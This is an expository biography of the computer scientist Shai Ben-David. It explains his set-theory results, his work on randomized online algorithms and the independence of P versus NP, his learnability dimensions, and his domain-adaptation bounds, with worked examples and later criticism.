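# Shai Ben-David: from set theory to the theory of machine learning

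## Training in set theory, and the ideas his later work rests on

Shai Ben-David is an Israeli-Canadian computer scientist and a professor at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. He studies the mathematical theory of machine learning, including what a program can learn from data, how much data it needs, and when no amount is enough. He trained as a set theorist, and his first research was on the sizes of infinite sets, a subject unrelated to data.

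The dates in the list below come from the academic biography on Ben-David's own page. The three undated visits at the end come from *Shai Ben-David*, a profile by the Vector Institute, a research institute in Toronto.

- Hebrew University of Jerusalem: student, up to a doctorate in set theory
- University of Toronto: postdoctoral fellow in mathematics and computer science, before 1987
- Technion (Israel Institute of Technology): computer science faculty from 1987
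- Australian National University, Canberra: visiting faculty, 1997–98
- Cornell University: visiting faculty, 2001–2004
- University of Waterloo: School of Computer Science, since August 2004
- ETH Zurich, TTI Chicago and the Simons Institute at Berkeley: visiting positions

His work draws on two sets of ideas: independence from the axioms of mathematics, and the standard theory of learning from examples.

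### Axioms and what they leave open

Almost all of mathematics follows from a short list of axioms about sets called ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. One axiom is that two sets with the same members are the same set. Another is that the subsets of any set themselves form a set. Mathematicians encode numbers, functions and probability distributions as sets, so a proof about any of these can be written out in full as a derivation from ZFC.

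A statement is independent of ZFC when the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. An older example from geometry shows how independence can be proved. For some two thousand years, people tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century, geometers showed that no derivation exists by finding curved geometries in which the other axioms hold and the postulate fails. Set theorists work in much the same way, building two universes of sets that obey ZFC, one in which the statement is true and another in which it is false.

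The best-known case is the continuum hypothesis. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired one to one. In *The Continuum Hypothesis*, Koellner (2011) recounts how Georg Cantor showed in 1874 that the whole numbers can be paired with the algebraic numbers (the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients) but not with the real numbers. So there is more than one infinite size. The continuum hypothesis is the statement that no infinite size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. Cantor failed to prove it. David Hilbert thought the question important enough to put it first on his list of problems for the twentieth century but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, also made no progress.

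The answer came in two parts, which *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, dates to 1940 and 1963. Kurt Gödel did the first and easier part by considering only the sets that can be defined stage by stage from earlier ones. He showed that ZFC and the continuum hypothesis both hold in this collection, now called the constructible universe. Paul Cohen did the second part by inventing forcing, a method for adding new sets to a universe under tight control. He used it to add so many new real numbers that intermediate sizes appeared. Both results assume that ZFC is free of contradiction. Forcing became the everyday tool of the field in which Ben-David trained, and the continuum hypothesis reappeared decades later in his work on EMX, a learning problem whose solvability is independent of ZFC.

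### Learning from examples

In the standard theory of learning, a learner sees examples drawn at random from an unknown source, each with a yes-or-no label, and has to pick a rule for labelling future examples from the same source. The set of rules it may choose from is called the hypothesis class. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed what is now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In its general form, a class is PAC learnable if there is a learning method that, for any error margin ε and failure probability δ above zero, needs only a fixed number of examples to pick a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. This number may depend only on ε and δ, and the same number has to work for every possible source. The smallest such number is the sample complexity.

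The simplest case is thresholds on a line, where each rule answers yes to every number at or above some cutoff. Suppose a true cutoff generates the labels, and the learner places its own cutoff at the lowest example labeled yes. It can then be wrong only on numbers between the two cutoffs. Its error exceeds 5% only if no example has landed in the stretch just above the true cutoff that carries 5% of the probability. With m independent examples, the chance of that is at most 0.95 to the power m, which drops below 1% at m = 90. Ninety examples are therefore enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, even though there are infinitely many possible cutoffs and the learner knows nothing about the source of the examples.

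The difficulty of learning a class of rules therefore depends on its VC dimension, not on how many rules it contains. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A threshold can label a single point yes or no, depending on whether the cutoff is below or above it, but no threshold labels the left of two points yes and the right one no. Intervals, which label points inside them yes and points outside them no, have VC dimension 2. An interval can cover both of two points, either one, or neither, which gives all four possible labellings. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.

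A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the sample complexity grows in proportion to the dimension. The class of rules that label some finite set of points yes and everything else no shows why infinite dimension prevents learning. These rules can label any finite set of points in any way. If a learner sees m examples drawn uniformly at random from 2m points, at least half of the points remain unseen. Every labelling of the unseen points is still possible, so an adversary can choose labels for which the learner does no better than guessing on them. The learner's expected error is then at least a quarter, however large m is.

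A set theorist would notice that the VC dimension in this theorem depends only on finite questions, namely whether a class can label a given finite set of points in every possible way. Infinite sizes between those of the whole numbers and the reals play no role.

### Jerusalem

Ben-David grew up in Jerusalem and studied physics, mathematics and psychology at the Hebrew University before he settled on set theory. On his page, he names Saharon Shelah and Menachem Magidor as his doctoral supervisors. Some short biographies mention only Shelah, but his own account is the better authority, and he later published with both men. He says the thesis was in set theory but gives no title or year. It probably dates from between 1978, when a paper from his master's work appeared, and 1986, by which time he was publishing from Toronto.

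In the earlier paper, *On Shelah's compactness of cardinals*, Ben-David (1978) studied a theorem of Shelah's about structures of certain infinite sizes. The theorem gives conditions under which a property of all the smaller parts of a structure carries over to the whole, which is what "compactness" means here. Ben-David removed one of Shelah's assumptions, found a new application, and proved several independence results for sizes the theorem doesn't cover. One of these results, partly due to A. Litman, concerns the transfer of models from small infinite sizes to larger ones, a question Ben-David returned to in 1986.

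### Three papers of 1986

The three papers all deal with the same place in the hierarchy of infinite sizes. The smallest infinite size is ℵ0, the size of the set of whole numbers, followed by ℵ1, ℵ2 and so on. The first size beyond all of these is ℵω. It is singular, meaning that it can be reached from below in fewer steps than its own size, in this case by the countable sequence ℵ0, ℵ1, ℵ2, …. The next size is ℵω+1. More generally, the next size after a singular size λ is written λ⁺. The papers are about which structures exist at λ⁺ and which of them imply the existence of others.

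One kind of structure is a tree. A tree with infinitely many levels and finitely many nodes on each level must contain an infinite branch. The matching statement can fail at larger sizes. An Aronszajn tree is a counterexample, with λ⁺ levels, fewer than λ⁺ nodes on each level, and no branch of size λ⁺. *Distributive Aronszajn trees* (Brodsky and Rinot, 2017) defines two extreme kinds of Aronszajn tree using antichains, which are sets of nodes no two of which lie on the same branch.

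- A special tree is one that λ antichains suffice to cover. A branch meets each antichain at most once, so no branch can be longer than λ, and the covering itself is the proof that long branches are missing.
- A Souslin tree has no antichain of size λ⁺ at all.

No tree is both. If λ antichains cover λ⁺ nodes, at least one of the antichains must have size λ⁺.

The other kind of structure is a square sequence, which Ronald Jensen devised while studying Gödel's constructible universe. Suppose we are building a tree in λ⁺ stages. At a limit stage, which has no stage immediately before it, we have to choose which of the many growing branches to continue. It helps to have a ladder, which is a list of earlier stages, of length at most λ, that goes all the way up to the limit and includes its own limit points. Finding one ladder for each limit stage is easy, but Jensen's square principle, written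 □, also requires the ladders to agree. If a stage on one ladder is a limit of earlier stages on that ladder, then its own ladder must consist of exactly those earlier stages. Choices made at one limit then fit those made at later limits.

By the definitions in *Robust reflection principles* (2015), full square allows one ladder per stage, and weak square, written □\*, allows up to λ. Weak square also requires every lower part of a ladder to be among the allowed ladders. Allowing λ⁺ ladders per stage gives "silly square", which is provable in ZFC. Jensen showed that weak square holds exactly when a special Aronszajn tree exists.

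Full square implies weak square, and Ben-David and Magidor (1986) proved in *The weak □\* is really weaker than the full □* that the converse fails at ℵω. By Jensen's equivalence, a special tree on ℵω+1 does not guarantee full square either. The paper also shows that the transfer property from Ben-David's master's work does not imply full square. Roughly, the property is that any theory with a model of size ℵ1 containing a marked part of size ℵ0 also has a model of size ℵω+1 containing a marked part of size ℵω.

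The theorem assumes that the existence of a supercompact cardinal is consistent. A cardinal κ is supercompact if, for every size θ, there is a truth-preserving map from the universe into an inner universe that contains every θ-long list of its own members, and the map fixes everything below κ and sends κ above θ. ZFC cannot prove that such cardinals exist, or even that assuming they exist is consistent. The proof needs an assumption of this kind because it must produce a universe in which full square fails at ℵω, and ZFC alone does not supply one. In the constructible universe, square holds everywhere. *On compactness of weak square at singulars of uncountable cofinality* (2022) explains that a failure of square at a singular cardinal takes considerable large-cardinal strength, and that square does fail above a supercompact cardinal. But ℵω lies far below any supercompact cardinal, so the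 difficulty is making square fail there while weak square holds. If supercompact cardinals turned out to be contradictory, the proof would establish nothing, though few set theorists expect that.

The two papers with Shelah compare the trees with each other. Jensen had shown that square yields a Souslin tree at λ⁺, given the generalized continuum hypothesis (GCH), which extends the original hypothesis to all infinite sizes. Ben-David and Shelah (1986), in *Souslin trees and successors of singular cardinals*, obtained such a tree from weaker assumptions. As Brodsky (2016) states their theorem in *Custom-made Souslin trees*, a weakened form of square is enough, together with some assumptions about the arithmetic of λ. James Baumgartner had proved that this weakened form can hold even where weak square fails. Together, the two results give a universe with a Souslin tree at λ⁺ and no special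 tree. Full square must also fail in that universe, so this result too relies on large cardinals.

In the opposite direction, *Non-special Aronszajn trees on ℵω+1* (1986), a four-page paper by Ben-David and Shelah, shows that the existence of a special tree implies the existence of an "almost Souslin" one. Brodsky and Rinot use the later name "distributive" for this intermediate kind of tree. Every Souslin tree is distributive, and no distributive tree is special. The proof relies on λ being singular. When weak square holds at a singular λ, one can choose all the ladders to be strictly shorter than λ, which makes it possible to continue the tree through all λ⁺ levels without forming a full-length branch.

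By the corollary, under GCH the Aronszajn trees at λ⁺ can all be special only if there are none. If there were any and all were special, the theorem would imply that a non-special one also existed, which is a contradiction. At ℵ1, by contrast, Aronszajn trees always exist, and it is consistent, even with GCH, that they are all special, according to a talk abstract on the mathematics video site Carmin.tv.

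The papers left open whether, under GCH, a special tree at λ⁺ also guarantees a true Souslin tree. Brodsky and Rinot still listed this as a conjecture in 2017, though they had by then removed one of the arithmetical assumptions from the 1986 theorem. Set theorists have also continued to use the work with Magidor. Apter and Cummings took it up in *A Global Version of a Theorem of Ben-David and Magidor* (2000). A third result in Ben-David and Magidor's 1986 paper concerns ultrafilters, which sort the subsets of a set into large and small in a consistent way. They showed that ℵω+1 can have an unusual ultrafilter. If the set is divided into ℵ1 pieces, for example, some countable collection of those pieces together forms a large set. Raghavan and Shelah used this result in *A small ultrafilter number at smaller cardinals* (2019) to build a universe in which unexpectedly few sets generate an ultrafilter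 on ℵω+1.

### Toronto

Ben-David had left Jerusalem by the time his paper with Magidor appeared. The byline lists Magidor at the Hebrew University and Ben-David in the Department of Mathematics at the University of Toronto. His Toronto fellowship also included the computer science department, and in 1987 he joined the computer science faculty at the Technion.

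## The Technion years: complexity, logic and the first learning results, 1987 to 2004

At the Technion, in Haifa, Ben-David took up algorithms and the limits of mathematical proof, and from 1992 he also published on learning.

### Randomization in online algorithms

An online algorithm must handle each request before the next one arrives. The standard example is paging. A computer keeps K pages of data in a fast cache and the rest in slower memory. When a program requests a page outside the cache, the algorithm must fetch it, which counts as a fault, and choose another page to evict. It makes this choice without information about future requests, so computer scientists compare its cost, here the number of faults, with the lowest cost possible in hindsight. An online algorithm has competitive ratio c if, on every sequence of requests, its cost is at most c times the lowest possible, plus a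 constant.

No deterministic paging algorithm has a ratio below K. If a program uses K + 1 pages and always requests the one missing from the cache, the algorithm faults on every request. Someone who knew the whole sequence would evict the page whose next request comes latest, and would fault at most once in K requests.

This trap works only if whoever chooses the requests, called the adversary, can predict the evictions, and an algorithm that tosses coins is harder to predict. Ben-David, Allan Borodin, Richard Karp, Gábor Tardos and Avi Wigderson studied how much the coins help. They presented their answer at a conference (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1990) and published the journal version, *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, in 1994. The answer depends on what the adversary gets to see.

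- An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but not its coin tosses. It fixes the whole request sequence in advance and pays the lowest possible cost for it.
- An adaptive online adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers. It must also serve each request itself at once, before the algorithm does.
- An adaptive offline adversary sees the earlier answers too, but serves the whole sequence at the end, at the lowest possible cost.

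Ben-David and colleagues proved that if a randomized algorithm achieves some ratio against the adaptive offline adversary, a deterministic algorithm achieves the same ratio, so randomization gives no advantage. They treated the problem as a game in which one player makes requests and the other answers them, and the requester wins once the answerer's cost exceeds the permitted multiple. If the requester had a winning strategy, it would beat every deterministic algorithm. It would also beat every randomized algorithm on average, because a randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. So if some randomized algorithm succeeds, the requester has no winning strategy. The answerer then always has a reply that keeps the requester from getting one, and always giving such a reply is a deterministic algorithm. Set theorists study infinite games of this kind, and Prabhakar Raghavan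 and Marc Snir used theorems about them to prove a parallel result.

Randomization can help somewhat against the adaptive online adversary. Suppose algorithm G has ratio c against this adversary, and algorithm H has ratio d against the oblivious one. If an adaptive offline adversary chooses the requests but serves them by running H, it becomes an adaptive online adversary, so G's average cost is at most c times H's. H's average cost is at most d times the lowest possible cost, because the requests depend on G's answers and not on H's coin tosses. G therefore has ratio c × d against the adaptive offline adversary, and by the game argument some deterministic algorithm has that ratio too. G can also take the role of H, so a ratio of c against the adaptive online adversary guarantees a deterministic ratio of at most c². Randomization can therefore reduce the ratio against this adversary to no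 less than the square root of the best deterministic ratio.

The game argument proves that a deterministic algorithm exists but gives no way to find it. Xiaotie Deng and Sanjeev Mahajan found a game in which a computable randomized algorithm is as good as possible, but no computable deterministic algorithm has any fixed ratio. But for many important problems, Ben-David and his coauthors could construct the deterministic algorithm explicitly.

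Randomization can help online algorithms, as paging shows. The University of Waterloo's *Shai Ben-David named 2025 Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada* (2025) therefore overstates this paper's result in summarizing it as showing that the belief that randomization may help "was essentially wrong". Against an oblivious adversary, the best randomized ratio for a cache of K pages is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which grows like the logarithm of K. For 100 pages it is about 5.2, compared with 100 for the best deterministic algorithm. Ben-David and his coauthors call this a dramatic example of what randomization can do. Against an adaptive online adversary, their theorem implies that no algorithm can get below about 19 for the same cache, and the simple method of evicting a random page achieves only 100. For paging, the oblivious adversary is usually the realistic one, since programs rarely choose their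 next page based on what the cache has evicted.

### Could P versus NP be independent?

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in fewer steps than some fixed power of the input length n. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Every problem in NP translates into SAT, so P equals NP exactly when SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm.

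In *On the Independence of P versus NP*, a 1991 Technion report that they later revised, Ben-David and Shai Halevi asked whether P versus NP had resisted proof because it is independent of the axioms. Forcing, the method Ben-David had trained in, can't settle whether it is independent, because P versus NP can be stated as a question about whole numbers and forcing leaves the truths about whole numbers unchanged.

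They worked instead with Peano arithmetic (PA), a system of axioms for the whole numbers that is much weaker than ZFC. Logicians already knew some natural statements that PA cannot prove. Aaronson, in *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* (2003), gives the example of Goodstein's theorem. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 40, the first step gives 22,876,792,455,041, yet the process eventually reaches zero from every starting number. PA cannot prove this, because the number of steps grows too fast as the starting number increases. PA can prove that a program always halts only if the program's running time stays below certain growth rates.

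#### Adding the true Π1 statements

A Π1 statement has the form "every whole number x passes this test", where a computer can carry out the test. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. If a Π1 statement is false, a single calculation refutes it. P ≠ NP has a more complicated form: for every polynomial-time algorithm, there is a formula on which the algorithm gets SAT wrong.

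Ben-David and Halevi added every true Π1 statement to PA as an axiom and called the resulting theory PA1. No computer could list these axioms, so nobody could use PA1 as a working system of proof. But a proof that PA cannot establish some statement because a function grows too fast also applies to PA1. Ben-David and Halevi argued that the same holds for every method of proving independence then known, except Kurt Gödel's method for self-referential statements and statements about proofs themselves. An independence proof for P ≠ NP by any of the other methods would therefore show that even PA1 cannot prove it.

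#### The approximation rate of SAT

They then found exactly when PA1 can prove P ≠ NP. The polynomial-time algorithms can be listed as M1, M2, M3 and so on, where Mi runs for at most n^(log i) steps. Each algorithm that fails to solve SAT has a shortest formula on which it errs. The approximation rate of SAT, R(i), is the length of the longest of these formulas for the first i algorithms. R is defined everywhere if P ≠ NP, but if P = NP, some algorithm on the list never errs and R is undefined from there on. If R grows fast, algorithms early in the list answer correctly on all formulas up to an enormous length.

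Their main theorem is that PA1 proves P ≠ NP exactly when R eventually stays below some function that PA can prove is defined everywhere. Some of these functions grow extremely fast. In one sequence of them, the first function is 2n, and each later function applies the previous one n times to n. Combining the whole sequence gives roughly the Ackermann function, which outgrows any tower of exponentials of fixed height, and PA can prove that much faster-growing functions are also defined everywhere.

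So if PA1 cannot prove P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or R repeatedly exceeds all of these functions. If the question is independent of PA1, the first case is impossible, because PA1 would prove P = NP if it were true. In the second case, one can solve SAT for a formula of length n by using each algorithm on the list to look for a satisfying assignment. A bad algorithm does no harm, since one can check any assignment it produces. The number of algorithms to try is roughly the inverse of R at n, which barely grows if R grows extremely fast, so the running time is close to polynomial.

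R has to exceed the other functions infinitely often, but not always. The argument therefore gives a nearly polynomial running time on infinitely many stretches of input lengths, each running from some n up to the Ackermann function of n, but no such bound between them. On these stretches, every problem in NP would be solvable in nearly polynomial time. Cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and no such function could be hard to invert at every large input length.

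The University of Waterloo describes the result as an equivalence between independence from a strong theory and "almost-polynomial-time SAT solvers". This description is fair if the strong theory is PA1 and the solvers need to be fast only on long stretches. The theorem does not show that P versus NP is provable. Ben-David and Halevi also could not show that a proof of P ≠ NP in PA1 would yield one in ordinary PA, and explained the obstacle in an appendix.

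#### How others judged it, and where the question stands

Aaronson concluded that current techniques probably cannot prove P versus NP independent of a theory as strong as PA, and that if P ≠ NP is unprovable there, showing this would take "utterly new techniques". He also argued that P ≠ NP must be either true or false whatever the axioms can prove, because, unlike the continuum hypothesis, it is about finite machines. He credited Stuart Kurtz, Michael O'Donnell and James Royer, whose paper appeared in 1987, with making the main observation independently. But Ben-David and Halevi cited that paper and described their work as following its approach.

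In *If "NP is not in P/poly" is barely true*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the logician Alasdair Urquhart (2008) concluded that trying to prove independence was not a fruitful line of research. Timothy Chow (2008) replied that Harvey Friedman had found Π1 statements that are not of Gödel's type and that ZFC cannot prove. PA1 contains all true Π1 statements as axioms, so it proves these. Chow's objection therefore counts against the claim that every known method carries over to PA1, but not against the theorem about PA1. Chow thought it mattered more that nobody he knew of suspected SAT was only barely harder than polynomial, which left little reason to suspect independence.

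P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) reported on a public project to solve it. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for computations built from addition and multiplication. They had already refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the VP ≠ VNP proofs had raised it to 96%. A day later, as Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, he said he felt that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". SAT is easier than many people expected, but an algorithm that beats exponential time can still be much slower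 than the nearly polynomial running time in Ben-David and Halevi's theorem.

### Learning with more than two labels

The VC dimension determines which classes of yes-or-no rules are PAC learnable. In 1992 Ben-David turned to rules with more than two possible answers, such as a forecast of sun, rain or snow. The condition that a class can label a set of points "in every possible way" has no obvious replacement for such rules, and researchers had proposed several different dimensions.

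In *Characterizations of Learnability for Classes of {0, ..., n}-Valued Functions*, Ben-David, Cesa-Bianchi and Long (1992) brought these proposals into one scheme. They used translations that turn each label into yes or no, or ignore it. For a given family of translations, the dimension is the size of the largest set of points for which some choice of one translation per point makes the translated rules produce every pattern of yes and no.

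Some families of translations give a finite dimension to classes that cannot be learned. Suppose the only translation turns snow into yes, and both sun and rain into no. A class that never predicts snow but assigns sun and rain in every possible way then has dimension zero, though no learner can learn it if there are infinitely many points. Ben-David and his coauthors called a family a distinguisher if, for any two labels, some translation in it turns one into yes and the other into no. They proved that distinguishers are exactly the families for which a class is learnable if and only if its dimension is finite. A 1993 version, *Characterizations of Learnability for Classes of {0,...,N}-Valued Functions*, extends the result to any reasonable way of scoring errors.

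Researchers can therefore use whichever of these dimensions is easiest to calculate. The theorem requires a fixed, finite number of labels, and learning works differently with infinitely many. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) uses the distinguishers in a version of the theorem for learners that must be computer programs and produce computable rules.

### Learning to predict numbers

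In *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (1997), Alon, Ben-David and colleagues used a dimension, introduced earlier by Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire, that ignores differences below a chosen scale γ. Older dimensions for real-valued functions counted every difference, however small, including those that may not matter, such as a tiny difference between two temperature forecasts.

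The scale-sensitive dimension of a class of functions with values between 0 and 1 is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters at scale γ. The class shatters a set at this scale if each point can be given a reference level such that, for every way of marking the points "high" or "low", some function in the class is at least γ above the reference level at each high point and at least γ below it at each low point.

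The paper illustrates why the scale matters with the class of all functions on the positive whole numbers whose value at x lies between 0 and e^(−x). At scale 0.01, high and low values must differ by at least 0.02. This is possible at x = 1, 2 and 3 but not at larger x, so the dimension is 3. At scale 0.001 it is 6. The dimension is finite at every scale, but the older dimensions are infinite for this class because they count differences of any size.

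The main theorem is about uniform convergence, which means that sample averages approximate the true averages over the whole source for all functions in a class at once. Learning usually requires this, so that a function that fits the sample well also predicts well. Alon and colleagues proved that uniform convergence holds for a class, with a sample size that works for every source, exactly when the class's scale-sensitive dimension is finite at every scale above zero. They also showed that if the dimension is finite at a single scale γ, sample averages converge to within 24γ of the true ones. If it is infinite at that scale, no sample size guarantees an accuracy finer than γ for every source.

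To prove this, they rounded the functions' values to a grid and counted how many functions could differ clearly from one another on n points. A class of finite dimension has at most n^(log n) such functions, up to constants in the exponent. Because this number grows far more slowly than exponentially in n, an earlier theorem of Richard Dudley, Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn gives uniform convergence.

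The theorem also answered a question from Kearns and Schapire about learning the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as rain tomorrow. They had shown that a class is learnable in this sense only if its dimension is finite at every scale, and Ben-David and his coauthors proved the converse. They proved it in a harder setting, where the values to predict can be any numbers between 0 and 1 and the best prediction rule may lie outside the class. The dimension soon became a standard tool. For example, Bartlett and Long used it to bound the expected error of a general-purpose learning algorithm in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (2023), a corrected version of a 1998 paper.

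### Computing time, embeddings and changing data

These theorems concern the number of examples needed, not computing time. Even when there are enough examples to identify a nearly best rule, finding it may take too long. The University of Waterloo credits Ben-David with some of the first results on this difficulty. In 1999 he and Peter Bartlett proved hardness results for approximation problems with neural networks. In 2000 he, Nadav Eiron and Philip Long showed that, for some natural classes, it is NP-hard even to find a rule that agrees with nearly as many examples as the best rule does. These results rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP. They also concern worst-case data, so a method may still work well on the data people actually have.

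In 2001 Ben-David, Eiron and Hans Ulrich Simon examined support vector machines, then among the most popular learning methods. These place the data in a space of many dimensions and separate the yes examples from the no examples with a flat boundary. The boundary generalizes well if the space has few dimensions or if there is a wide gap between the two sides. Ben-David and his coauthors proved that for most finite classes of a given VC dimension, even a small one, neither is possible. A class can therefore be easy to learn in principle but poorly suited to this method. The result is about typical classes, however, and those that people choose in practice may be exceptions.

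Ben-David also worked on data whose source changes over time, which standard PAC learning does not allow for. In 1996 he, Bartlett and Sanjeev Kulkarni presented a paper on learning a changing rule by exploiting the structure of the change. His collaboration with Bartlett therefore began before he visited the Australian National University in 1997–98. He does not link that visit, or his later stay at Cornell, to particular papers.

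In 2004 he published a method, with Daniel Kifer and Johannes Gehrke, for detecting change in a stream of data. The method compares an earlier sample of the data with a recent one. It searches a chosen family of sets, such as intervals, for one that contains a noticeably larger share of one sample than of the other. If the family is large, some set might show a difference by chance. Uniform convergence limits this risk, because if the family has finite VC dimension, large samples from the same source will probably agree closely on all of the sets at once. The method can therefore keep false alarms rare without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, though it will miss changes that none of the chosen sets reveal.

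## Waterloo: shifted data, clustering, a textbook and community offices, 2004 to 2016

Ben-David joined the University of Waterloo's School of Computer Science in August 2004. He writes on his page that he has been looking at popular methods of machine learning and data mining that "seem to lack clear theoretical justification". In slides for a 2012 talk, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, he listed reasons for wanting theory, including knowing when not to use a method and "the joy of understanding".

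### Training on one kind of data, predicting on another

PAC learning assumes that future examples come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption fails when a new user installs a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users, because everyone's mail is different. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. The learner has labeled examples from a source domain and has to predict in a target domain, where it typically has many examples but few or no labels.

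John Blitzer and his coauthors already had a method for one such task, labeling each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on. They had labeled text from the Wall Street Journal but wanted to process biomedical abstracts. Their method, a heuristic called structural correspondence learning, describes words by how often they occur together with features common in both domains, so that words with similar roles get similar descriptions. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues offered a theory of why it worked, which they extended in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010).

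#### The bound

The main result holds for every rule h in the hypothesis class:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + joint error

If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10 and the joint error is 0.02, the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17, and estimating each of these three terms requires different data.

- **Source error** is the probability that h is wrong on a source example. Estimating it takes labeled source examples.
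- **Divergence** measures how differently the rules in the class behave in the two domains. Take any two rules and compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The largest gap, over all pairs of rules, is half the divergence. Estimating it takes examples from both domains, but no labels.
- **Joint error** is the smallest total that any single rule in the class can achieve when its errors in the two domains are added together. Estimating it takes labels from both domains.

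The proof compares h with the best joint rule. Suppose that rule is wrong on 1% of examples in each domain, which gives the joint error of 0.02. Since h is wrong on 5% of source examples, the two rules disagree on at most 6% of them. The disagreement rate can rise by at most half the divergence, or 0.10, from source to target, so the rules disagree on at most 16% of target examples. The joint rule is wrong on 1% of target examples, so h is wrong on at most 17%.

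The 2006 paper compared the domains only on the sets that single rules label yes, which isn't enough. Two rules can each label half of the examples yes in both domains, yet agree on every source example and disagree on every target example. The 2010 paper fixed this by comparing the domains on the sets where pairs of rules disagree.

Researchers estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If the best classifier of the right kind errs on 45% of an evenly mixed sample, half the divergence is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. A finite VC dimension ensures that large samples give a reliable estimate, as in Ben-David's earlier work on change detection. But finding the best classifier can take too long, so Ben-David and colleagues used one that was easier to find in their experiments. This can make the domains look closer than they are.

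The joint error is a harder problem. Suppose the new user wants exactly the newsletters that everyone else marks as spam. The new user's mail may look just like everyone else's, so the source error and the divergence stay the same, but no single rule works for both the new user and everyone else. Detecting this requires target labels, and someone with enough of them to measure the joint error could train on them instead. For their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and his coauthors assumed that the joint error was negligible, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. The assumption is plausible, but it rests on knowledge of language, and the learner can't check it.

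#### What the experiments found

In 2006 the researchers trained word taggers on 100 labeled sentences from the Wall Street Journal, using three representations of the text. They estimated the divergence, which can be at most 2, from a million words of unlabeled text, half from each domain.

| Representation | Training loss on news | Estimated divergence | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
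| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations of features | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Random combinations make the two domains look alike but also destroy the information the tagger needs. Structural correspondence learning keeps both quantities low and has the lowest error, as one would expect from the theory. The improvement over the original features is modest, though, and three representations on one task are only an illustration.

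The 2010 paper also analyzed how to combine many source examples with a few labeled target examples. Source data introduces a bias that adding more of it cannot remove, while the error from having few target examples shrinks as their number grows. With enough target examples, even an infinite amount of source data should therefore be ignored. The bound puts this threshold at about 3,130 target examples for values close to those in the review experiments (a VC dimension of 1,601 and a total gap of 0.715 between the domains).

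In tests with clothing reviews as the target, the measured error rose and fell much as the bound predicted when the weight on the target data changed, but the bound's values were far too high to be useful. With books or DVDs as the source, the estimated distance alone exceeded one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

#### How far adaptation can go

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), by Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, examined which assumptions about the two domains a learner needs. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David and Urner proved that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of these examples can be unlabeled target data, and the learner needs only as many labeled source examples as in ordinary PAC learning. Unlabeled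 target data, which is often easy to obtain, therefore provably helps in these settings.

#### Recent uses and criticism

The 2006 paper suggested a new kind of algorithm that would make the domains look alike while keeping the source error low. Many later methods do this, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that aligning the inputs can increase the joint error. This happens, for example, when half of the source mail is spam but only a tenth of the target mail is. If a representation makes source and target mail indistinguishable, any rule that uses it must mark the same share of each as spam, so its two error rates add up to at least 0.40. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) raises the same problem of unequal proportions and measures the divergence on inputs and labels together.

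Other papers use the bound but leave out the joint error. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which trains models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning, treats this error as effectively zero because larger models should eventually do almost perfectly on both tasks. That is a forecast, so it gives no guarantee for present models. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), on adapting robot models to a particular machine, more cautiously calls the bound a "structural analogy". It argues that training on target data leaves the divergence unchanged but makes it matter less.

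Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that the divergence can be as large as possible even when adaptation is easy. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo and yellow in every later one. One rule ignores the pixel, and another gives the same answers as the first when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow. The two rules agree on all the training photos and disagree on all the later ones, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound is useless, even though nobody expects a real image classifier to fail because of one pixel.

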